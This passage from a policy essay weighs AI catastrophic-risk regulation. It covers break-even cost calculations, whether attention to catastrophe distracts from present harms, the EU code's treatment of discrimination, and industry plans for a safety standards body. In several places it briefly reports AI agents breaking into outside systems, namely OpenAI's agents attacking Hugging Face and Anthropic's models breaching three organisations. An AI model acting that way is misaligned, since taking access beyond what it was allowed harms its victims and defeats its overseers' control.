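They expect ordinary business practice to catch such a system early. In their example, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, the theft would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign" long before anyone trusted the robot with something important. The events of July 2026 support only half of this prediction. OpenAI's agents did misbehave early, but the company resumed its tests, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face.

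Narayanan and Kapoor's policy argument doesn't depend on that prediction. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps against a biological attack whether or not the attacker used AI.

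The Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* allows for precaution but asks for stronger justification when a measure acts before harm occurs, restricts companies that are not the attackers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so restricting access gains little time. They note that society survived earlier computer worms mainly through better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than restrictions on access to computers. Bommasani and colleagues instead conclude from the Morris worm that secure design would have been cheaper at the start. The two lessons are compatible, since a country can both require safer design and prepare for failures.

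Resilience also requires acting on uncertain evidence. Hospitals and power companies have to pay for defences against attacks that may never come, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done little to help them. But this money is less likely to be wasted, because better defences also work against attackers who don't use AI.

Some people who expect far greater change from AI reach similar conclusions. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's gradual effects so far do not show that it will remain like earlier technologies, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right. *Radical Optionality* sees a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, and argues that deep uncertainty is a reason to build government expertise now.

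Narayanan and Kapoor, Casper and colleagues, and the California group all support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, also recommends that policymakers set up reporting that generates evidence. These researchers mostly disagree about restrictions such as licences and bans on release. Parts of industry oppose the milder duties too. The Consumer Technology Association, for example, lobbied against SB 53.

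### The break-even probability

Even a mild duty costs something, and a simple calculation shows how likely a catastrophe must be for a standard to be worth its cost. Let p be the yearly probability of the catastrophe without the standard, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that the standard removes, and C the yearly cost of the standard. The standard prevents an average loss of p × L × r a year, so it pays if:

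p > C / (L × r)

If a standard costs $100 million a year and removes 10% of the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it breaks even when the catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. A supporter of the standard has to prove only that the probability exceeds that figure, not that the catastrophe is likely. Changing the estimated cost, risk reduction or size of the loss would change this threshold.

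| Yearly cost | Loss | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 trillion | 10% | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | $1 trillion | 10% | 1% |
| $100 million | $1 trillion | 1% | 1% |
| $100 million | $100 billion | 10% | 1% |
| $100 million | $1 billion | 10% | 100% |

The last row uses the property-damage threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophe. A standard that costs $100 million and prevents one in ten disasters at that threshold would barely pay for itself, even if one were certain to occur every year. To justify the standard on financial grounds, its supporters would have to expect much larger disasters, several a year, or a greater reduction in risk.

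The two sides in 2024 were in effect disputing these numbers. The Chamber of Progress treated p as negligible. Andreessen Horowitz argued that C was high and r close to zero, in which case no plausible value of p would justify the bill. Wiener replied that C was modest because developers had already promised to run the tests. But if they would have run them anyway, the bill would also have removed little risk, so his argument works best for a company that would break its promise without a legal requirement.

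### When an assumed loss can justify anything

The formula would justify any measure, however expensive, if the assumed loss were large enough. If an analyst values human extinction at $1,000 trillion, the $100 million standard breaks even at an annual probability of one in a million. If the analyst also counts everyone who might have lived in the future, the required probability falls towards zero. No present method can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from no risk, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no viable way even to quantify rigorously the risk of unexpected failures in large general-purpose models. The result would therefore depend on the size of the assumed loss.

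Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI because they see neither a record comparable to the accident data used to price car insurance nor a model as precise as the deck from which a poker player calculates odds. They add that a policy's effects are uncertain in direction as well as size. If restricting powerful models also kept them from the people who defend hospitals and power grids, r could be negative, and a huge assumed loss would then count just as heavily against the standard.

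The formula is still useful for ruling out weak proposals. An analyst can limit L to losses that someone has described in detail and check whether the standard's benefits exceed its costs under both optimistic and pessimistic assumptions. A standard that passes this test only if the loss is astronomical needs some other justification.

Supporters of testing and reporting duties also argue that these duties cost less than restrictions and that a legislature can repeal them. But a reporting rule that costs a tenth as much as a restriction and removes only a tenth as much risk has the same break-even probability, so low cost alone does not justify it. The case for the rule depends on the value of what the government learns.

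Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a suspected danger is real. If it is, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, and a restriction that costs $2 billion a year would halve it. Imposing the restriction now would save an average of $250 million a year, far less than it costs. If a $20 million testing programme could show whether the danger is real, the government could impose the restriction only if it is, for a net gain of $3 billion a year. With a 5% chance of that gain, the average is $150 million a year, so the tests are worth paying for even though the current evidence doesn't justify the restriction.

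This example assumes a perfect test. If the test also gave a false alarm for one in ten dangers that were not real, a danger that tested positive would have only about a one-in-three chance of being real. The restriction would then save about $1.7 billion a year on average, still less than its cost. The government would need a second test before acting, and would remain exposed to the possible danger while it waited for the results.

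A government can't fully reverse a reporting rule either. It can repeal the duty, but it can't take back a trade secret that has become public, and firms that sell audits will lobby to keep them compulsory. Some of the harms of having no rule are harder to reverse, though, because nobody can recall an open model's weights once they are released or undo deaths.

Reporting duties must also cover the right events to produce evidence. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds limits in the European duty and warns that incidents like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported. It cites two other incidents that became known only later, including a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. A duty that applied only to released models would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to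 release it.

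## Whether attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms

A standard on catastrophic risk could also draw attention and money away from harms that AI already causes, an effect that the break-even calculation leaves out. Some company executives make this argument. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, criticised the focus on existential threats at the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and contrasted them with "immediate" and "tangible" risks. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention.

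Many people who distrust the companies agree that attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a position that *Big bang, low bar* disputes. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called such fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

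These critics could mean that people worry less about biased hiring after hearing about extinction risk, that regulators move staff and money from other work to catastrophic risk, or that drafters leave present harms out of standards. Any one of these could be true without the others. An experiment can test the effect on public worry, but evidence about regulators has to come from their budgets and work programmes, and evidence about standards has to come from successive drafts.

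### Headlines about extinction and public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested how such narratives affect public worry. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

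Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the headlines consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

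The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares those ratings with the control group's.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
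| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 (May), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they occurred | 1–10 | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The fall of 0.42 points is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in June. The June experiment had no British participants and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one from each category. But it was larger, and its reported figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely among Americans.

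In June, participants also thought that present harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read. The public therefore seems able to worry about both kinds of harm.

However, participants read a handful of headlines once, and years of news coverage could have a different effect. They also scored each kind of harm separately, so they could raise one score without lowering the other, whereas a legislative committee with one free afternoon for hearings must divide that time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle what happens to funding and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented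 social and environmental harms less visible.

### Four supposed effects of talking about extinction

Critics usually make the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, where its steps are hard to check. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs it as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies frame the public debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does now.

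For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose to $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks.

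There is less evidence on how companies frame the debate. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures. This shows that a company will respond to an embarrassing present harm, but one example is weak evidence of what companies emphasise to legislators.

Their main legislative example is California, where Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as weapons. Legislators evidently had time for present harms, though nobody knows what else California would have passed without the long fight over SB 1047.

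Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention is not always a fixed quantity. They cite evidence that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as concern about extinction rose, and that organisations working on present harms kept their funding. But interest in AI was growing generally. If searches about AI rose tenfold while searches about AI bias doubled, bias would have only a fifth of its former share. Interest in AI ethics could therefore grow even if concern about extinction crowded out some of it.

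They concede that some trade-offs are real. A developer worried about present harms might spend money removing biased and toxic text from its training data, which may do nothing to prevent an AI system from escaping control. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, without ruling out that distraction sometimes happens. One of them, Risto Uuk, is not a neutral party because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023.

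The reconstruction is also easier to refute than a critic's actual argument might be, because it puts all four effects in one premise. A critic needs only one effect that is real and diverts attention. Someone who thinks regulators have too few staff to address both catastrophic risks and present harms could drop the claims about hype and executives.

### Staff and task groups

Bias has kept a place in the NIST consortium's work on American AI standards. According to FedScoop, one of the consortium's six task groups studies bias and other limitations of generative tools, and another works on chemical and biological security. The first deals with a well-documented present harm and the second with a potential catastrophe. The other four, on testing, measurement science, documentation, and risks and their effects, could serve either purpose. But the list of groups does not show how many people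 or hours each one gets, so biosecurity could still be receiving far more resources than bias.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces EU rules on general-purpose models, shows how the competition for staff could work. In July 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of the EU's code on severe risks published a statement with the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They backed a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. Work on biased hiring software would suffer if the Commission filled the safety unit by transferring the officials who do it, but not if it hired everyone from outside. The experts asked for more money, but money a government spends on AI safety staff cannot also pay for inspectors for hiring software.

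Some of the work addresses both catastrophic risks and present harms. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts in fields including weapons, critical infrastructure and discrimination about 27 safeguards. In the experts' view, three stood out as effective against several kinds of systemic risk: incident reports and the sharing of security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. An agency that builds an incident-reporting system for cyberattacks can therefore use much of it for reports of discrimination too. The tests themselves overlap far less, since virology questions written by a biologist don't help detect biased summaries of CVs.

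Experts on AI risk do not all put catastrophe first either. When Saeri and colleagues asked them for their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, and 22.1% included disinformation.

### Discrimination in the European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show they are meeting these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code in several drafts, and industry, academics and civil society commented on each. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.

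| Draft | Place of discrimination | Developer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Last on the list of systemic risks | Assess it |
| Second, December 2024 | On the compulsory list | Assess it |
| Third, March 2025 | On an optional list | Consider it if reasonably foreseeable; assess it further only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities |
| Final, July 2025 | An example of a risk to fundamental rights | Consider it when listing possible risks; assess it in full if it qualifies as systemic |

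The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) complained that the first draft treated discrimination narrowly and left out invasions of privacy and sexually abusive content, despite clear evidence of both. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, the third draft narrowed the scope further, leaving only four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

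The drafters' reasons were legal. They read the Act as covering only risks from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate. They also thought the other risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". American trade groups similarly argue that existing regulators should regulate AI where it is used, but the European drafters applied this reasoning to discrimination and kept weapons on the list for developers.

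CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes both reasons. It cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it, so discrimination can increase with a model's capabilities. It also points out that the Act measures systemic risk by a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and a bias in one model can affect every product that other companies build on it.

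CDT also found gaps in the other laws. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. A company that builds a high-risk system has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

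A company that builds hiring software on another developer's model can test the model's summaries of CVs for bias, hide applicants' names or switch to another model. But it usually cannot retrain the model, and CDT notes that the third draft did not require the developer to tell such companies how it had checked its training data for bias. Leaving the problem to the software company would therefore rule out some of the best ways to fix it.

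The final text, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), partly reversed the change. It kept the four compulsory risks but dropped the optional list. A developer now has to compile its own list of possible systemic risks, and the code gives non-discrimination, privacy and sexual images of children as examples that developers "will draw upon". The code also names discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk. However, a risk still counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, so a developer could list discrimination and then decide that it does not qualify.

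Even a developer that keeps discrimination on its list has more freedom in dealing with it than with the four compulsory risks. For those four, it must define measurable levels of danger based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. For any other risk, it can use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. This is reasonable for discrimination, which does not rise in steps with the model's ability as hacking does, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the developer has set a demanding limit.

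The code's rules on incidents cover present harms more firmly. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of its model's involvement, a death within ten, and a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights within 15. Large-scale discrimination could therefore lead to a report even if the developer had never assessed that risk.

Of the three versions of the distraction claim, the one about the text of standards has the best support, because the drafters removed discrimination from the compulsory list but kept four severe risks on it. This does not prove that concern about catastrophe caused the removal. The list could have included all five risks, and the drafters' interpretation of the Act would have excluded discrimination even if nobody had mentioned loss of control.

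### What companies asked for in Europe

The four compulsory risks suit the large frontier developers fairly well. Chin notes that these companies' own tests typically cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they could reuse much of their existing work. Compulsory assessments of discrimination would have required more work. These companies therefore had a reason to prefer a short list of severe risks, which is the opposite of what follows from Cohere's argument.

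The public record does not show that they asked for one. The European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association focused on the burden the code would impose. It said the second draft would endanger trade secrets and the security of models, and it wanted more time for comments (CCIA Europe, 2024). After the third draft, the group's policy manager, Boniface de Champris, objected to duties on copyright and transparency and to "burdensome external risk assessments" (Euronews, 2025). Developers had to assess only the four severe risks at that point, so his last objection was mainly to stricter checks on those.

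Hugging Face objected to the choice of risks. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) criticised the drafters for enshrining "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while weakening transparency, and said the combination worried smaller organisations. This complaint is closer to Cohere's position than to a request for a list of catastrophes.

However, public statements are an incomplete record. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 336 responses to a survey on the second draft alone, and separate workshops for model developers. Some companies may have used the survey or workshops to ask for discrimination to be removed from the list.

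Civil society groups openly wanted the code to require developers to consider risks to rights again. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warns that if this were optional, developers could withhold information about risks to rights from the companies that build on their models, and the code would be a poor basis for later standards. CDT's copy of the letter adds that outside assessors would examine only the risks the developer had chosen to identify.

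### A position that covers both kinds of harm

CDT took a different view of NIST AI 800-1, the American guidance on misuse, which does not cover bias. In 2025, CDT called the second draft a marked improvement and accepted that one document could not deal with every risk. It asked developers not to treat the omission as permission to ignore bias, and referred them to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its companion on generative AI.

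CDT's two positions are consistent. It accepted a narrow document in the United States because NIST had written other guidance on the missing harms, and opposed one in Europe because it thought the other laws left gaps. On this view, a standard can be limited to catastrophic misuse as long as another document adequately covers discrimination. The American arrangement is fragile, though, because if the Commerce Department's planned revision of the AI Risk Management Framework weakened the guidance on bias, AI 800-1 would not replace it.

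CDT also observed that much of AI 800-1 would help with harms outside its scope. A developer that anticipates and plans for risks, tests a model thoroughly before release and monitors it afterwards can do the same for bias. CDT wanted developers to consult social scientists as well as technical specialists, because social scientists know more about how attackers behave and how abusive images spread. That knowledge would help with both severe misuse and harms that are already common.

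Monitoring can also cause present harm. To catch someone seeking help with a weapon, a developer may search conversations in which other users discuss their health, money or marriages. CDT recommended techniques that show the developer only anonymous, aggregated information about what users ask. These protect privacy better than reading everyone's conversations, but they may make it harder to identify a user who is planning an attack.

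## Commercial interests on both sides of the dispute

In 2023 Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, complained that talk of existential threats distracted from tangible risks. Three years later he accused the largest American laboratories of using fear of AI to write rules in their favour. He called for "evidenced standards, not a cartel" in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay Cohere published on 13 September 2026.

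In the essay, Gomez takes severe risk more seriously than Cohere did in its 2025 safety policy. He writes that AI needs guardrails, that he does not downplay the risks, and that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. The last point is about what attackers can do, so he apparently accepts trends in ability as evidence, as well as past disasters. He objects to who writes the standards, and someone who fears a catastrophe could share that objection.

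### The plan for a standards body

Gomez's essay came a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to "pace the frontier" by slowing development so that safety work could catch up. Amodei wanted independent evaluators to work permanently inside every American frontier laboratory, and preferred a law that would bind unwilling companies too. He also asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law "for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article opposing him.

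The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing a shared standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In July he proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release, with federal oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves.

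By late September the companies were planning to create a body without the government that would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

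FINRA depends heavily on the government. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. A private AI body could not force a developer to join, and nobody outside the industry could veto its rules. OpenAI says that industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards, but Congress has not passed any.

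### Antitrust law and the word "cartel"

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In the July 2026 newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral explains that courts ask whether cooperation between competitors stays close to its stated purpose and whether the competitors have shaped it to suit themselves. A court can therefore rule against companies that sincerely fear a catastrophe. The government withdrew its guidelines on such cooperation in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

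A cartel restricts supply or fixes prices. Laboratories that agreed to delay their models would be restricting supply, as oil producers do when they agree to pump less, but warning one another about a new form of cyberattack would not restrict it. The founders of a standards body might choose tests that catch dangerous models, but they could also restrict supply by choosing tests that their own models happen to pass and a rival's fail.

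Anthropic and OpenAI differ over the waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the companies did not need one for their current talks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrower exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that legislators had added it to the annual defence bill, but it is unclear what happened to it after that.

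Some critics reject the exemption altogether. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks.

### How a rule can help the companies it binds

If a testing rule cost every developer $20 million a year, a laboratory with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a developer with $200 million would spend 10%. If the rule also drove out enough small developers to bring the laboratory $100 million in extra profit, the laboratory would be $80 million ahead after paying for compliance. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

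Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Amodei is both a bootlegger and a Baptist, a comparison taken from a story by the economist Bruce Yandle. In the story, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally. The newspaper makes the comparison because Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators on its own and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

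However, a company that sincerely feared a race would make the same request, because slowing down alone would lose it customers to less careful rivals and the danger would remain. The request therefore can't reveal Anthropic's motive. Details of a proposal, such as whether its costs rise with a company's size and who approves the evaluators, are more informative.

The American Conservative warns that regulation will "strangle new companies in the cradle", but the effect on new companies depends on the rule. The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would exempt most start-ups from publishing a safety framework and undergoing a yearly audit. However, a challenger that had just passed the bill's revenue and spending thresholds would face a heavier burden, relative to its size, than the leading companies.

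The magazine's point about a slowdown is harder to answer because frontier laboratories spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and OpenAI's losses have grown along with its revenue. If they all slowed down together, each could cut its spending without fear of falling behind. This gives them a financial reason to support a joint slowdown, though not necessarily a demanding safety test.

### Credit ratings and car dealers

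Gomez supports his charge with two historical cases. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. It recognised three rating agencies and published no criteria for others to qualify. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three recognised agencies, and they went on to give top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

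His account leaves out that the SEC recognised several more agencies before mergers brought the number back to three. In 2006 Congress established a formal way for new agencies to register.

| | Credit ratings from 1975 | Proposed AI standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the evaluators | The SEC | A body founded by the companies under evaluation |
| Who pays | The issuers of the bonds | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal |
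| Legal force | Capital rules relied on the ratings | None, unless a law or contract refers to its standards |

Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and AI laboratories would probably pay for most of their own testing in a similar way. Hassabis wrote that funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The laboratories would also have more control than bond issuers had, since their own body would certify the auditors.

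But the rating agencies failed because they were too lenient. The barrier to entry kept out other agencies, not small companies that wanted to issue bonds. More agencies might not have helped, because a bank could take its business to whichever promised the best rating. The case is therefore a better argument against letting developers choose and pay their evaluators than against strict standards on catastrophic risk.

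Gomez's other case began in 1985, when European carmakers obtained an exemption from competition law. They had argued that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced cars because cars were complex and safety-critical. The European Commission later narrowed the exemption, and in 2002 made it conditional on manufacturers giving independent garages the technical information needed for repairs.

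This example shows more clearly how companies can use a safety argument to exclude others, but it concerned agreements between each manufacturer and its dealers. The AI laboratories are direct competitors, and competition law generally treats agreements among competitors more severely. The closest AI equivalent is probably a developer's control over who may use its strongest models. For example, aicentral reports that members of Project Glasswing, a group Anthropic formed to look for flaws in critical infrastructure, got exclusive access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had a security reason for the restriction, since the model is very good at hacking, but membership is also commercially valuable.

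The nuclear industry offers a more favourable precedent. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* explains that the companies depended on one another's conduct because an accident at one plant had damaged the whole industry. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979.

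AI companies share that incentive, but the institute worked alongside a government regulator that could shut down a plant. Most American power companies at the time were also local monopolies, so they had little to gain by driving each other out of business, whereas the three AI laboratories compete for the same customers.

### What the objectors stand to gain

Cohere also has a commercial interest in this dispute, because an essay warning the world not to trust Silicon Valley helps advertise a Canadian alternative. The company sells models that banks and governments can run on their own computers. When the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its strongest models in June 2026, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, reported a "huge number of inbounds" from companies and governments worried about depending on American suppliers. In September Cohere signed a merger agreement with the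 German company Aleph Alpha that valued the combined business at about $20 billion, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026).

Gomez accepts some forms of concentration. "We have to back champions and not spread our bets," he told Fortune (2026) about how countries other than the superpowers should support AI. Cohere is an obvious candidate for such support.

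A standard limited to observed risks would bring Cohere a direct saving that is modest for a company of its size. Active Site's laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million, so two a year would cost $3.8 million. Cohere would benefit more from avoiding release delays, possible liability and customer demands for tests that have little to do with office work. In 2025 Cohere told the White House that "enterprise risks are different" and warned against uniform rules and unnecessary burdens.

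Publishers of open models have more at stake because they can't recall a model once it is released, so a strict standard could prevent a release altogether. Cohere, which publishes open models, signed a letter supporting them in the summer of 2026. BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that OpenAI and Google also signed, while Anthropic did not. On this issue, then, two of the three companies that Gomez accuses of forming a cartel agreed with him.

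Open models can also help defenders. The American Conservative points out that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM, to analyse the July attack because Claude's safeguards interfered. A standard that kept such models off the market could make the next attack harder to investigate.

Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, that the prediction that AI could destroy humanity was "not grounded on science" and called such talk irresponsible. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had endorsed Amodei's call. Axios' *What they're saying* (2023) lists Nvidia among Cohere's investors, so Huang and Gomez are not entirely independent critics.

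Nvidia's safety policy covers weapons, but Cohere's 2025 policy did not. Huang rejected a prediction about the end of humanity. That prediction is a much stronger claim than the view that a developer should test whether its model can help with a weapon.

### Lobbying and political donations

According to Il Foglio, companies reported spending $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in 2025, about one and a half times the combined cost of four federal market regulators. The newspaper takes this as a sign that companies want favourable rules more than no rules. But the total covers every industry, so it does not show how much AI companies spent or what they asked for.

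Frontier AI developers and their executives have put money into both sides of the dispute. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for lighter regulation and started with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger AI rules.

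### How much a speaker's interest should count

A speaker's financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it does not refute the claim. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. A laboratory that would profit from regulation warns of such dangers 90% of the time when they are real and 60% of the time when they aren't. Its warning is weak evidence of danger, and should raise the official's estimate to only about 14%. A warning from someone who is just as likely to warn of a real danger, but raises false alarms only 10% of the time, should raise it to 50%. Reassurance from a company that sells chips should likewise be treated as weak evidence of safety.

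Discounting a company's claims because of its commercial interest matters most when outsiders can't check them. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's private biology trials, so its interest is a good reason to want independent trials. They depend less on Anthropic for evidence about hacking, because the UK's AISI has measured the same ability. Admissions that embarrass the company making them also deserve more weight. Anthropic searched its records and reported that its models had broken into three organisations, a disclosure that exposed it to criticism and possible legal claims.

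Il Foglio makes one criticism that would be equally valid if Amodei had no commercial interest. He predicted that within six to twelve months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newspaper objects that he did not explain how he reached this forecast. Gomez's point about evaluators paid by the companies they judge also holds regardless of what Cohere hopes to sell.

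Gomez's opinions also predate the proposals he is attacking, so he evidently did not invent them to resist the 2026 plan. In June 2023 he called debates about human extinction an "absurd use of our time" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd'*). That September he talked to Axios (2023) about why companies that serve businesses need different rules from those that serve consumers. But Cohere was already selling to businesses in 2023, so his consistency does not show whether he holds these opinions out of conviction or commercial interest.

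People outside the companies that might profit from regulation also worry about catastrophe. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee how developers contain models with strong hacking abilities. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) says the scientists considered voluntary commitments insufficient. They agree with Gomez that the laboratories should not supervise themselves, but they want strict containment rules.

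### The voluntary commitments and their deadlines

The first formal result of the September debate was another voluntary agreement, the four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it at the White House on 29 September, and it centres on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Nvidia thus accepted outside audits two weeks after Huang dismissed the direst predictions. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the agreement as a path to self-regulation but says it leaves some questions unanswered.

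On 3 December the signatories met officials and promised to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Nobody can penalise a company that misses a date. The laboratories' own standards body does not appear to have started work by the time of the meeting.

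Gomez got little of what he wanted. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that he said solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, and praised President Trump for opposing self-regulation. Trump then endorsed an arrangement in which large American companies choose their own auditors.

### Remedies for capture

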